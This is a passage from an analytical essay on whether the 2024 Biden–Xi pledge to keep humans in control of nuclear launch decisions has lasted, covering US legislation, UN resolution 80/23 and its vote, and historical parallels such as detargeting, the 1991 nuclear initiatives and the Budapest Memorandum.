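The provision is weaker as a restraint. Lieu and Markey wrote that the United States "already requires" the principle, but their own summary uses "should", which Congress tends to use when it declares a policy without forbidding anything. In April 2023 they had proposed a stricter bill, which would have banned spending federal money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. It did not become law. A spending ban would have had more force, because officials can be punished for spending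 money in ways that Congress has prohibited.

The national security memorandum of October 2024 is more precise but easier to undo. Biden's White House issued it with a framework that turned the 2022 formula into an instruction, telling agencies not to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. A successor can replace the memorandum without a vote because it rests on the president's own authority. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order on AI that had called for the memorandum, and told officials to review the policies that had followed from the order. The revocation did not by itself cancel the memorandum, but it showed how quickly a new president can remove the basis for a predecessor's AI policy.

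The best evidence of continuity is the May 2026 report in which, as the Arms Control Association noted, the Trump administration kept a human "in the loop" in all cases. This was a statement of American policy and did not need Xi's agreement. On paper, the American rule has survived the change of president rather well, but the joint promise has faded. That may be enough for someone who mainly worries that Washington will automate its own forces. It does less to reassure officials in Beijing, who have to decide whether to believe a policy that no American president has promised them since Biden.

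The 2026 dispute over companies' AI models matters here because suppliers can also limit how the armed forces use AI. A company might forbid them to use its model to launch nuclear weapons, or build the model to reject such requests. If the Department of War obtains unrestricted use, as it reportedly demanded, those limits disappear and only the government's own rules remain. The demand does not show that anyone in the Pentagon wants AI to launch nuclear weapons, since the department could have many other reasons for it. But it makes it more important whether Section 1638 is a prohibition or only a declaration.

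The history of nuclear command gives another reason to expect continuity. Predelegation outlasted Eisenhower, although officials under Kennedy and Johnson had misgivings about it. New presidents inherit working procedures from the armed forces, and changing them takes time and attention. That difficulty would protect human control for as long as humans staff the system, but it would also make it harder for a new president to reverse any automation a predecessor had quietly introduced.

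### What research on new leaders has found

Political scientists have studied more generally whether new leaders break their predecessors' commitments. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examined when states violated their military alliances. It distinguished new leaders who rely on the same groups in society as their predecessors from those who come to power with different supporters, as when one party replaces another. Leaders with different supporters have more reason to want a different foreign policy.

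Countries that were not democracies were more likely to break an alliance after a leader with different supporters took power. The researchers found no such effect in democracies. They argue that policy changes less when a democratic government changes because its leaders need broad support and share power with other institutions, while dictators who owe their position to a new group can change course more freely.

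In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) found a similar pattern in how states vote in the United Nations. A country's votes tended to shift more when a new leader had different supporters from the previous one, and again the effect was stronger outside democracies. A UN vote has much smaller consequences for a government than breaking an alliance does, and in that respect it is more like the human control pledge.

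Trump came to power with different supporters from Biden's. These findings would still lead one to expect American commitments to hold up fairly well, and the record since 2025 roughly fits, since the policy continued under the new president. But one case is weak support for a pattern, and the alliance research does not carry over easily. States write alliances down, and many ratify them. In the United States, a president who wants to leave one has to deal with the Senate, the armed forces and the ally. A president can stop repeating a sentence from a readout without having to deal with any of them. If these institutions are what make democracies reliable, they protect Section 1638 much better than they protect the Lima sentence.

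McGillivray and Smith (2008) argued in *Punishing the Prince* that when a leader cheats, other states can punish that leader instead of the whole nation by refusing to cooperate until someone else takes over. The successor then starts with a clean record. The threat of this punishment gives leaders a reason not to cheat, particularly in democracies, where voters can easily replace a leader who has ruined the country's relations abroad.

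The theory implies that a promise from a departing leader is weak. Biden had nothing to fear from such a punishment, and Trump could say he had never promised anything. If Beijing thinks about reputation this way, it will judge Trump by his own words, and the Lima sentence will carry little weight until he repeats it. This is a better reason to renew the promise than any doubt about American policy, and it applies whenever a new president takes office.

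### China's untested half

China has had no change of leader since 2024, so nobody knows whether its half of the pledge would survive one. The only evidence is how Xi has behaved since the American president he made the pledge with left office. In Washington and Shenzhen, he continued to call for human control of AI. According to Croucher, he also called in Shenzhen for the abolition of nuclear weapons. He did not connect the two subjects in the published texts, and China does not seem to have complained that the United States had also stopped connecting them.

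If the findings on alliances apply here, the risk that a new Chinese leader would abandon the promise depends on how the succession happens. A successor chosen by the Communist Party's present leadership would probably rely on much the same groups as Xi and have little reason to disown a statement that requires so little. Someone who won power in a struggle within the party might have different supporters and priorities. China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, so there is no deadline for a succession of either kind.

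A contested succession would also expose a gap in the Lima sentence, a pledge of human control over the decision that doesn't specify which humans. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. If rival factions each claimed that authority, officers might not know whose order to obey, even though the pledge would be intact.

In the United States, by contrast, the date of the next test is known, because Trump's term ends in January 2029. When Wang Yi explained the new relationship with Washington in May 2026, he said it would guide the two countries "over the next three years and beyond", and three years is roughly what was left of that term. He also said that both sides should maintain "policy continuity" and that it was very important for them to honour their words. Wang was talking about relations in general, and above all about Taiwan. The same standard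 would apply to what Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima, but neither Beijing nor Washington has yet invoked it in that case.

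## How the same governments vote and sign in multilateral forums

If the human control pledge is becoming a norm, the governments that made it should be willing to accept it in a text written by another government. In the autumn of 2025, Mexico proposed a United Nations resolution on AI in nuclear command that quoted their own promises. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

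### What the Assembly demanded

The central paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until the weapons are eliminated. "Demands" is a strong verb for the Assembly, since the resolution is not legally binding.

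The Assembly then urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines affirming that command systems containing AI will stay under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. It also urged these states to "operationalize" the principle by turning it into working procedures. They could choose to tell other states about those procedures, as far as national security allowed. In the last two paragraphs, the Assembly called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

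The Assembly's demand covers the whole command system, from warning to launch, so it goes well beyond the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It goes less far beyond the joint 2022 wording of the United States, Britain and France, which already covers warning and launch, but only for "critical" actions. The Assembly left that word out of its demand.

In the preamble, the Assembly took note of what China and the United States had affirmed in Lima and urged "other similar explicit declarations". It also tied the Lima sentence to military AI, which the sentence itself doesn't do. It quoted the wider formula that France, Britain and the United States had issued together, but credited it only to France and Britain.

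Mexico drafted the text with five other states: Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, as the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) records. All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright and which no nuclear-armed state has joined. That might have made the nuclear powers suspicious, but the resolution never mentions the treaty. Mexico had been consulting other governments since July, and its delegate stressed that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new mechanism, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). (The First Committee is where the Assembly's members deal with disarmament before the full Assembly votes.)

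Egypt voted in favour but thought Mexico had conceded too much. Its delegate regretted that the text had lost a considerable part of its ambition during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back" (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

### The roll call

The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, as RSIS, a school of international studies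 in Singapore, reported in January 2026.

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a companion resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The UN's account names every state that opposed it or abstained, so the two votes can be compared.

| State | Own human control pledge | Vote on nuclear command (80/23) | Vote on military AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 | Against | Against |
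| United Kingdom | 2022 | Against | For, or absent |
| France | 2022 | Against | For, or absent |
| China | 2024 | Abstained | For, or absent |
| India | 2025, while explaining its vote | Abstained | For, or absent |
| Pakistan | None known | Abstained | For, or absent |
| Russia | None | Against | Against |
| Israel | None | Against | Against |
| North Korea | None | Against | Against |

A state's pledge did not predict its vote on nuclear command. France and Britain had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but they voted with Russia and North Korea, which had made no such promise.

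On 3 November 2025 India's delegate told the committee that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". This counts as a human control pledge, though a modest one, because it is a government's public statement that humans will decide. With India included, five of the nine nuclear-armed states have made the pledge, one more than the four whose promises figured in the diplomacy around Lima. India's pledge covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi's had, and India made it while explaining why it would not support the resolution.

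### The reasons they gave

France spoke for all three Western nuclear powers after the committee vote on 31 October. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) covers nine drafts and has three sentences on this one. The three countries said they could not support it because it did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then reaffirmed their commitment to human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, repeating the full 2022 wording.

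The Trump administration publicly repeated the wider version of the pledge one day after Trump met Xi in Busan without renewing the Lima sentence. But it did so among allies, in a statement explaining why it had voted against a resolution on the same subject.

The complaint about AI's benefits has some merit. The preamble discusses opportunities only for verifying and carrying out disarmament, and doesn't mention how AI might make warning systems more reliable. Several other governments raised similar concerns but voted differently from the three nuclear powers. Australia, an American ally, said the text would have gained from more balance but voted for it, calling it an "important demand signal". Switzerland also voted yes, though it wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection, cited the balance of risks and opportunities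 and abstained. If the lack of material on benefits was their real objection, the three nuclear powers could also have abstained.

Russia's objections were more fundamental. Its delegate said that such talks should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons and that the initiative was premature. The delegate argued that governments did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and that without agreed language any declaration in this field would be "speculative in nature" and open to varied interpretations.

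This is probably the closest Russia has come to officially explaining why it has never made the pledge, because the argument applies as much to the Lima sentence as to Mexico's resolution. The argument is partly right, since nobody has settled what human control requires in a warning centre. But governments often agree on a principle before they agree on its meaning, and Russia did not offer a definition of its own.

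India shared some of Russia's doubts but drew a milder conclusion. Its delegate said that AI in nuclear command was complex and that governments lacked a common understanding of the concepts. The delegate also said that AI might improve command systems and that a technology as a whole "should not be stigmatized". Pakistan, according to RSIS, objected that the text left out risks outside command systems and did not account for how differently nuclear-armed states run those systems and disclose information about them.

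China's reasons are the least clear. RSIS reports only that they resembled those of the other nuclear-weapon states. China's comments on a Japanese draft about the road to disarmament, made in the same committee on 30 October, offer a hint. Its delegate opposed turning nuclear transparency into a uniform standard and said each country should take such measures voluntarily, in line with its own conditions. A government with that view would have had trouble supporting Mexico's draft, which urged states to publish doctrines and explain how they applied them, even though this reporting was voluntary.

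During the debate, Israel explained its votes on five other nuclear texts but not on this one, which is unsurprising because it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea's delegate objected to paragraphs in other resolutions and said that no resolution should put the country's right to nuclear weapons up for discussion.

### The principle, the text or the forum

One could conclude that the Western powers never meant what they promised. They voted against a non-binding text that was close to their own wording and that Mexico had already softened, and the reason they gave did not stop Australia from voting yes. Abstaining would have expressed the same reservation with less damage to their position.

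Yet nobody in the debate argued that a machine should be allowed to start a nuclear war. The three governments repeated their promise in full in the same paragraph that rejected Mexico's draft. A government trying to abandon a promise would more likely have avoided mentioning it, so norm researchers would count this as a sign that the three still accept the standard.

They may instead have objected to this text, or to the UN as the place for it. The forum clearly mattered to the United States, which explained its vote against the companion resolution by saying that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Klare points out that in 2024, under Biden, the United States voted for a similar resolution on military AI. The committee was the same and the text was similar, so the change of administration is the most likely reason for the change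 of vote.

A different president might not have supported the resolution on nuclear command either. Britain and France neither opposed the companion text nor abstained on it, so they presumably voted for it and had no objection to the UN discussing military AI. They voted against only the resolution that dealt with nuclear weapons.

These two governments and Washington vote against nuclear resolutions almost habitually. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), compiled by a disarmament group that follows the committee, lists many drafts on which the three asked for a recorded vote. Many other states usually vote against these texts too. Fifty states voted against a text called "Reducing nuclear danger" and 45 against the annual resolution on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Mexico's text drew only nine votes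 against, so at least 41 of the states that opposed "Reducing nuclear danger" did not vote against it. Few states have joined the nuclear powers in opposing some other texts, such as one on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, which drew eleven votes against. Still, most of their allies evidently did not think solidarity was a good enough reason to vote against the principle of human control.

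The most persuasive interpretation comes from RSIS, which suggests that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about how states should behave, and that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against this. They are willing to announce human control as their own policy, but much less willing to have 118 other governments decide what it covers and ask for published proof.

If that is right, the vote is a setback for the view that the pledge is becoming a norm. Unlike a norm, a policy that several governments happen to share gives outsiders no standing to complain, and each government can reword it when it likes. The vote also fits the tactical view, under which we would expect governments to resist attempts to spell out what they have promised. The best evidence that a norm is forming is that the United States, Britain and France restated their promise when no summit required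 it, and that India made one for the first time.

The resolution's supporters also differed among themselves. Zimbabwe's delegate did not want it read as permission to use nuclear weapons as long as a human gave the order. Zimbabwe and Iran both insisted that risk reduction could not replace disarmament. Many non-nuclear states see human control as a stopgap until the weapons are gone, while the states that own them see it as a way to keep them safely. The two groups can use the same phrase for a long time while wanting different things, which may be a bigger obstacle to a shared norm than the lack of a paragraph on AI's benefits.

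### China's votes and the Seoul summit

The Seoul summit helps explain China's conduct. In September 2024, about sixty governments, including the United States, endorsed the summit's *Blueprint for Action* on responsible military uses of AI. Its passage on nuclear weapons followed the allied wording of 2022 very closely and covered all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use them. China attended the summit but declined to endorse the document, two months before Xi accepted the Lima sentence.

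Both texts covered the same subject, but the Lima sentence was narrower because it left out any mention of informing and executing the decision. Xi also agreed to it with one other leader, as an equal, rather than adding China's name to a document that the United States and its friends had largely shaped. Either difference could explain why China declined in September but agreed in November.

The December 2025 votes help a little to separate these explanations. China did not vote against or abstain on the companion resolution about military AI, so it was presumably ready to support a UN text on the subject. It still abstained on the resolution about nuclear command, which covered both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the whole system around it. This suggests the wording matters to Beijing at least as much as the forum. China seems willing to promise that a human will decide, but reluctant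 to promise anything about the software and officers that inform that human. This interpretation rests on three occasions, and a detailed Chinese explanation of any one of them could overturn it.

In a white paper of November 2025, China called for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. Days later, on 1 December, it abstained on a General Assembly resolution about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. The resolution urged governments to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement so that they could negotiate later. It passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. China may have had good reasons to dislike the text, but this was another case of a government that supported human control in its statements and held back when others proposed to write rules about it.

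### A Coruña

The next summit after Seoul took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and both the United States and China declined to endorse its document. The American refusal was the bigger change, since the United States had endorsed the Seoul document.

The summits are not UN meetings, so dislike of the UN cannot fully explain the administration's objection, which is evidently wider. When the American delegation voted against the companion resolution, it warned, as Klare quotes it, of "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. An official who fears that will be wary of any international document on AI, including one signed outside the UN.

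The refusal to sign the A Coruña document is weak evidence about nuclear policy. A government can stay out of a general document on military AI for reasons unrelated to launch orders, and three months later the same administration reported that it kept a human "in the loop" in all cases. Together with the UN votes, the refusal shows that the administration keeps the rule at home but withdraws from forums where other countries might have a say in it. China's position has changed less. It stayed out of the Seoul document before its promise to Biden in Lima and out of the A Coruña document afterward, so the promise did not make Beijing more willing to join.

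The loss to the pledge is mostly practical. Dozens of governments had been using these meetings to work out what responsible military AI involves, and the two countries with the most advanced AI are now not party to the result. If they ever agree on what human control means, they will probably do so in the bilateral dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September 2026, and other nuclear-armed states may then decide that the definition doesn't apply to them.

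### The 2026 Review Conference and the next vote

The NPT review conference, to which the allies had submitted their promise in 2022, met again in New York in the spring of 2026. Unlike the General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, the conference adopts its final document by consensus, so any wording in it on AI and human control would have had the consent of Russia and China as well as the three Western powers.

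The conference ended on 22 May 2026 without consensus, although France, Britain and the United States had said the previous October that they wanted it to succeed. So the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty still have no agreed text on the subject.

The failure in 2026 is better evidence of poor relations among the nuclear powers than of what any of them thinks about AI, and it should not be read as a rejection of human control. Under a consensus rule, one unresolved dispute blocks the whole document, including passages that everybody could accept. Austria's delegate had complained about this in the First Committee, recalling that in 2022 governments made progress on several nuclear subjects but could not adopt the results because they disagreed on unrelated matters.

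Resolution 80/23 put the subject back on the General Assembly's agenda for the autumn of 2026, which lets governments raise it but does not guarantee a vote. No vote on a successor text appears to have been publicly reported yet, though one may well have taken place. A second vote would be more revealing than the first. Switzerland has asked for more detail on how to ensure human control of nuclear weapons in particular, Japan has offered to keep talking to Mexico, and Australia has encouraged Mexico to keep engaging with the nuclear powers. If Mexico added a paragraph on how AI could make nuclear command safer, the reason Britain and France gave in 2025 would look sincere if they then abstained or voted yes, and like a pretext if they voted no again.

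The states most eager to put the principle in writing have no nuclear weapons. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended a conference at the UN by calling for the weapons to be kept under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. The nuclear powers did not attend. In April, *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian think tank ORF, had listed this divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the main limits on what the Assembly's resolution could achieve, along with rivalry among the powers and their uneven commitments.

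## How earlier security promises made without a treaty fared

No nuclear-armed state voted for Mexico's resolution, so the human control pledge remains, as it was in Lima, a promise that each government words and interprets for itself. Washington, Moscow and Beijing have made similar promises before, several of them long enough ago to judge how they fared.

The U.S. State Department's annual report to Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), uses "violation" only when a state breaks a legally binding agreement, because that may entitle other states to legal remedies. It uses "non-adherence" when a state breaks a political commitment, which gives nobody a legal claim.

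### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, a few weeks after a failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would give up most of its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for battlefields and ships. The army would bring its ground-launched weapons home and destroy them. Surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft would stop carrying theirs in normal circumstances. Bush said he would do this regardless of how Moscow reacted, but invited Gorbachev to take similar steps.

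Gorbachev answered on television on 5 October. He promised that the Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells, its nuclear mines and the warheads for its tactical missiles. It would also take tactical weapons off its ships and general-purpose submarines and move its air defence warheads into central storage. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the exchange as "reciprocal unilateral commitments", which were politically but not legally binding and which neither side could verify.

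Bush acted quickly because he doubted that the Kremlin could keep control of its arsenal as the Soviet Union broke up, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Estimates of the Soviet stockpile of tactical weapons ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. The Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Bush's speech, so diplomats would hardly have had time to negotiate a treaty.

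The successor states stood by Gorbachev's promise after he resigned and the Soviet Union dissolved. On 21 December 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to send every Soviet tactical weapon on their territory to Russia by July 1992. Gorbachev resigned four days later, but all three republics still did what they had agreed. On 29 January 1992, Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed Gorbachev's pledges on Russia's behalf and added to them, promising to eliminate a third of the sea-based weapons, half of the air defence warheads and half of the air-launched weapons.

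Yeltsin had good reasons to renew the promise. He wanted other governments to accept Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, and taking over Soviet promises helped with that. Russia was also nearly bankrupt and could not afford to maintain so many ageing warheads. Moscow had at least as much reason as Washington to get nuclear weapons out of newly independent neighbours. The promise therefore survived the Soviet collapse, but Yeltsin would have wanted to do much of what it required anyway.

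The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads in 2003. Russia has released very little information. In 2007 a Russian general, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said Russia had cut its tactical weapons by 50% in the air force, 60% in the missile defence troops and 30% on nuclear submarines. These figures come close to what Yeltsin promised. Verkhovtsev also restated Moscow's commitment to eliminate all the ground forces' tactical weapons, but he gave no figure for those cuts.

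Russia seems to have broken its promise about nuclear weapons for its ground forces. In October 1991 a Soviet deputy foreign minister told American officials that once Moscow had carried out the measures on Gorbachev's list, it would have no warheads left for any land-based missile below intercontinental range. In April 1999 the Russian press reported that the country's Security Council had approved a nuclear role for the Iskander, a new short-range land-based missile. Yeltsin, who had renewed the promise seven years earlier, was still president. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia that month over Russian objections, and the bombing probably influenced the decision more than any change of personnel did.

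US assessments of whether Russia has kept its pledges have varied. In the mid-2000s the State Department said Russia was carrying them out "for the most part", as the Arms Control Association reported, but complained that Moscow would not say what had become of its artillery shells and mines. In 2020, under Donald Trump, American officials concluded that Russia was not adhering to all of its pledges and that it no longer considered itself bound to eliminate the ground forces' warheads. Two years later, under Joe Biden, they found Russia in compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Nothing suggests that Russia gave up the Iskander's warheads between the two findings. The 2025 US compliance report has no chapter on the pledges.

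The verdict could change easily because the promises were made in speeches, and neither side ever precisely defined which weapons it meant or what counted as eliminating or withdrawing them. "Human control" also lacks a precise definition, so a future American administration could reach a different judgment of China's conduct from its predecessor's simply by interpreting the term differently.

Even so, the initiatives removed more weapons than many treaties have. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 1,794 nonstrategic warheads, the current term for roughly the same weapons. That is at least five-sixths fewer than in 1991, though many of the old warheads would have worn out anyway. The estimate is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* quotes a figure of 1,477 from the same research group.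 Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate after US Strategic Command published its own figure, not because they had seen new warheads.

Both halves of the bargain now look less secure. Russia said in 2005 that it kept all its tactical nuclear weapons on its own territory, but President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said in December 2024 that his country was hosting "dozens" of Russian warheads. Kristensen and colleagues had found no conclusive public evidence of this by March 2026. Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile that would return tactical nuclear weapons to American attack submarines in the 2030s.

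### Missiles aimed at the ocean

The promises that nuclear powers made in the 1990s about where they aimed their missiles are the closest parallel to the human control pledge. Keeping those promises required only a change of settings, while the initiatives required soldiers to move and destroy things.

Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin met in Moscow in January 1994 and announced a new stage of "mature strategic partnership" (*Moscow Declaration*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994). They said they would order their forces to detarget their strategic missiles by 30 May. From then on, the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries" (*Mutual Detargeting*, Federation of American Scientists). Russia made similar agreements with Britain that February and with China in September.

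In practice, three of the four American missile types then in service held no target data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The older Minuteman III's computers needed a constant reference, so crews targeted those missiles at open ocean. Crews could reverse either change in seconds to minutes.

Neither side could check the other's missile targeting under the detargeting agreement. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* noted that outside observers were not allowed to confirm it, but argued that the agreement still made an accidental nuclear war less likely, because a missile that escaped Moscow's control would at least not be heading for the United States. Bruce Blair of Brookings disagreed, arguing that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically revert to its previous target. If Blair was right, the Russian half of the promise gave no protection against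 an accidental launch, the one situation where it might have saved lives.

Supporters valued the promise mostly as a symbol of better relations, but The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* argued that it had far-reaching implications for how Washington, Moscow and the other nuclear powers planned for war. It is hard to find much evidence of this. The United States and Russia kept drawing up plans to strike each other, which the promise never required them to stop doing.

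Yeltsin showed how loose these commitments were at a ceremony with NATO leaders in Paris in May 1997. He announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles targeted at NATO countries, which would have been a huge step. His aides quickly explained that he meant only that Russia would stop aiming the missiles at those countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). The Minnesota Daily's *Yeltsin promises detarget nuclear missiles* reported that American officials did not know how many Russian missiles had been aimed at NATO, so they could not have judged how significant either version was.

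In Beijing on 27 June 1998, Clinton and Jiang Zemin promised not to aim their countries' nuclear missiles at each other. That spring an American newspaper had reported a CIA assessment that China aimed 13 of its 18 long-range missiles at American cities, so Clinton could present the agreement as an answer to a real worry. China had previously wanted an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first in return, but it agreed without one. Western analysts believed that China stored its warheads apart from its missiles. If so, the missiles would have needed hours of preparation before a nuclear strike, wherever they were aimed.

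As in Lima, a Chinese leader agreed to one narrow sentence about nuclear weapons with an American president who wanted a result from the summit, while larger nuclear questions stayed unresolved. Both promises concerned the workings of a command system that foreigners cannot see, and neither required China to change its practice.

No government appears to have formally withdrawn the detargeting promise. The five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared in May 2000 that they had no missiles targeted at any country. The Pentagon's 2010 nuclear review kept open-ocean targeting as standard American practice, and the five states repeated their declaration in January 2022. By then, all the leaders who had made the original promises had left office, and Washington's relations with Russia and China had gone from partnership to open hostility.

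No one outside the governments that promised not to target anyone with their nuclear weapons knows whether they have kept that promise. In February 2022 Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert, less than two months after reaffirming that they were not targeted at anyone. Russian crews may have loaded targets that day or left the settings alone. A government can repeat the promise whether or not it is keeping it, so the repetition reveals almost nothing about its conduct.

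The Pentagon now believes that China is moving some of its missiles towards launching on warning of an attack. If that is correct, the detargeting promise matters more for China than it did in 1998, even though its wording has not changed, because an accidental launch has become more plausible. The Lima sentence could also come to matter more. Beijing did not have to change anything to comply with it in 2024, but it would be a significant constraint if Chinese officers later wanted software that could respond faster than they can.

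The parallel is weaker when it comes to how quickly a promise can be broken. A crew can retarget a missile in minutes, but most governments would need years to automate a launch, so they are less likely to break the human control pledge on impulse during a crisis.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise followed an American threat of sanctions. Obama had signed an order in April allowing them against foreign hackers, and by late August American newspapers were reporting that officials had drawn up sanctions against Chinese companies. Shortly before the two leaders met, Xi sent his security chief to Washington to negotiate.

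The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Chinese hackers had recently stolen the personnel files of millions of American government employees, but that theft would not have broken the promise because the hackers were not helping a company. To prove a breach, American officials had to show both who had stolen the data and what they meant to do with it.

Unlike nuclear command, hacking leaves evidence with its victims. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, which examined 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected of working from China. Intrusions fell from about 60 a month in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The drop looked like a success for a promise less than a year old.

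However, FireEye found that the decline in intrusions had begun in mid-2014, over a year before Obama and Xi met. Suppose the monthly count had already dropped from 60 to 20 (an invented figure) when the two presidents made their promise, and then fell to 10. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would credit the promise with preventing 50 intrusions a month, but it could have prevented at most 10, and fewer if the count would have kept falling anyway.

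FireEye offered several other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter central control. Security researchers had exposed Chinese operations in embarrassing detail, and in May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking companies. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and some groups may have become better at hiding. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the months after the summit.

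In October 2017, after the change of president, Trump's officials and their Chinese counterparts agreed to keep carrying out the promise. But in November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was well outside the agreement, and the US Trade Representative found that China was still supporting theft from American companies' networks. In December American prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their suppliers. China denied the accusations.

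The American evidence was detailed and other governments agreed with it, although Washington was by then in a trade war with China and had good reason to publicise bad behaviour. Britain's foreign secretary said the hacking went against promises China had made to Britain and to the G20 in the autumn of 2015. Several governments cited the same standard in condemning the same conduct, which is what researchers look for when they ask whether a norm exists, but this did not stop the hacking.

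Xi was in office both when China made the promise and when, according to the United States, China broke it. The threat of sanctions had helped to produce the agreement, but that threat lost much of its force once Trump was imposing tariffs on China for many other reasons. Beijing could no longer expect good behaviour in cyberspace to keep relations with Washington calm.

### The sentence of 1985 and the Budapest Memorandum

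Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war must never be fought. Nobody could verify this statement, because it expresses a belief and sets no rule about weapons. But a gap in its history is relevant to the silence since Lima. Russian officials say they proposed repeating the statement during Trump's first term and got no agreement. Biden and Putin then repeated it in June 2021, before the five-power statement of January 2022, and Trump himself endorsed it in Shenzhen in 2026. One administration's reluctance to repeat a statement therefore does not mean that it has been abandoned for good.

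The Budapest Memorandum is the most notorious of these promises. According to a White House briefing (1994), Clinton, Yeltsin and Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, signed a three-way nuclear agreement in the Kremlin on the same day as the declaration on detargeting. Ukraine would send Russia the roughly 1,900 strategic warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in Budapest that December to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had shipped out its last warheads by mid-1996.

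The parties have never agreed on the Budapest Memorandum's legal status. American negotiators insisted on "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine, but the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that normally means guarantees. In 2013 the American embassy in Minsk said the parallel memorandum with Belarus was not legally binding. Ukraine has treated its memorandum as an international agreement. Its parliament had made joining the NPT conditional on receiving security guarantees, and in 2014 the government registered the document with the United Nations, which publishes treaties.

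By then Russia had seized Crimea. Putin argued in March 2014 that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. He was using a change of government in Ukraine as a reason to drop a promise, even though Yeltsin had taken on the Soviet Union's promises after that state ceased to exist. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the Budapest Memorandum contains other commitments.

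A clearer legal status for the Budapest promises would probably not have helped Ukraine. Russia had also promised to respect Ukraine's borders in a 1997 friendship treaty, which both countries ratified. Nor did it help that Russia and the United States jointly reaffirmed the Budapest promises in December 2009, a little over four years before Russian troops took over Crimea.

Ukraine carried out its part of the bargain in a single act that it could not easily undo. Russia had promised restraint, which it had to keep choosing every year, and it broke that promise after Ukraine had already done its part. All the governments that make the human control pledge promise continuing restraint and none gives anything up first, so the pledge does not have this imbalance.

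### The Iran nuclear deal

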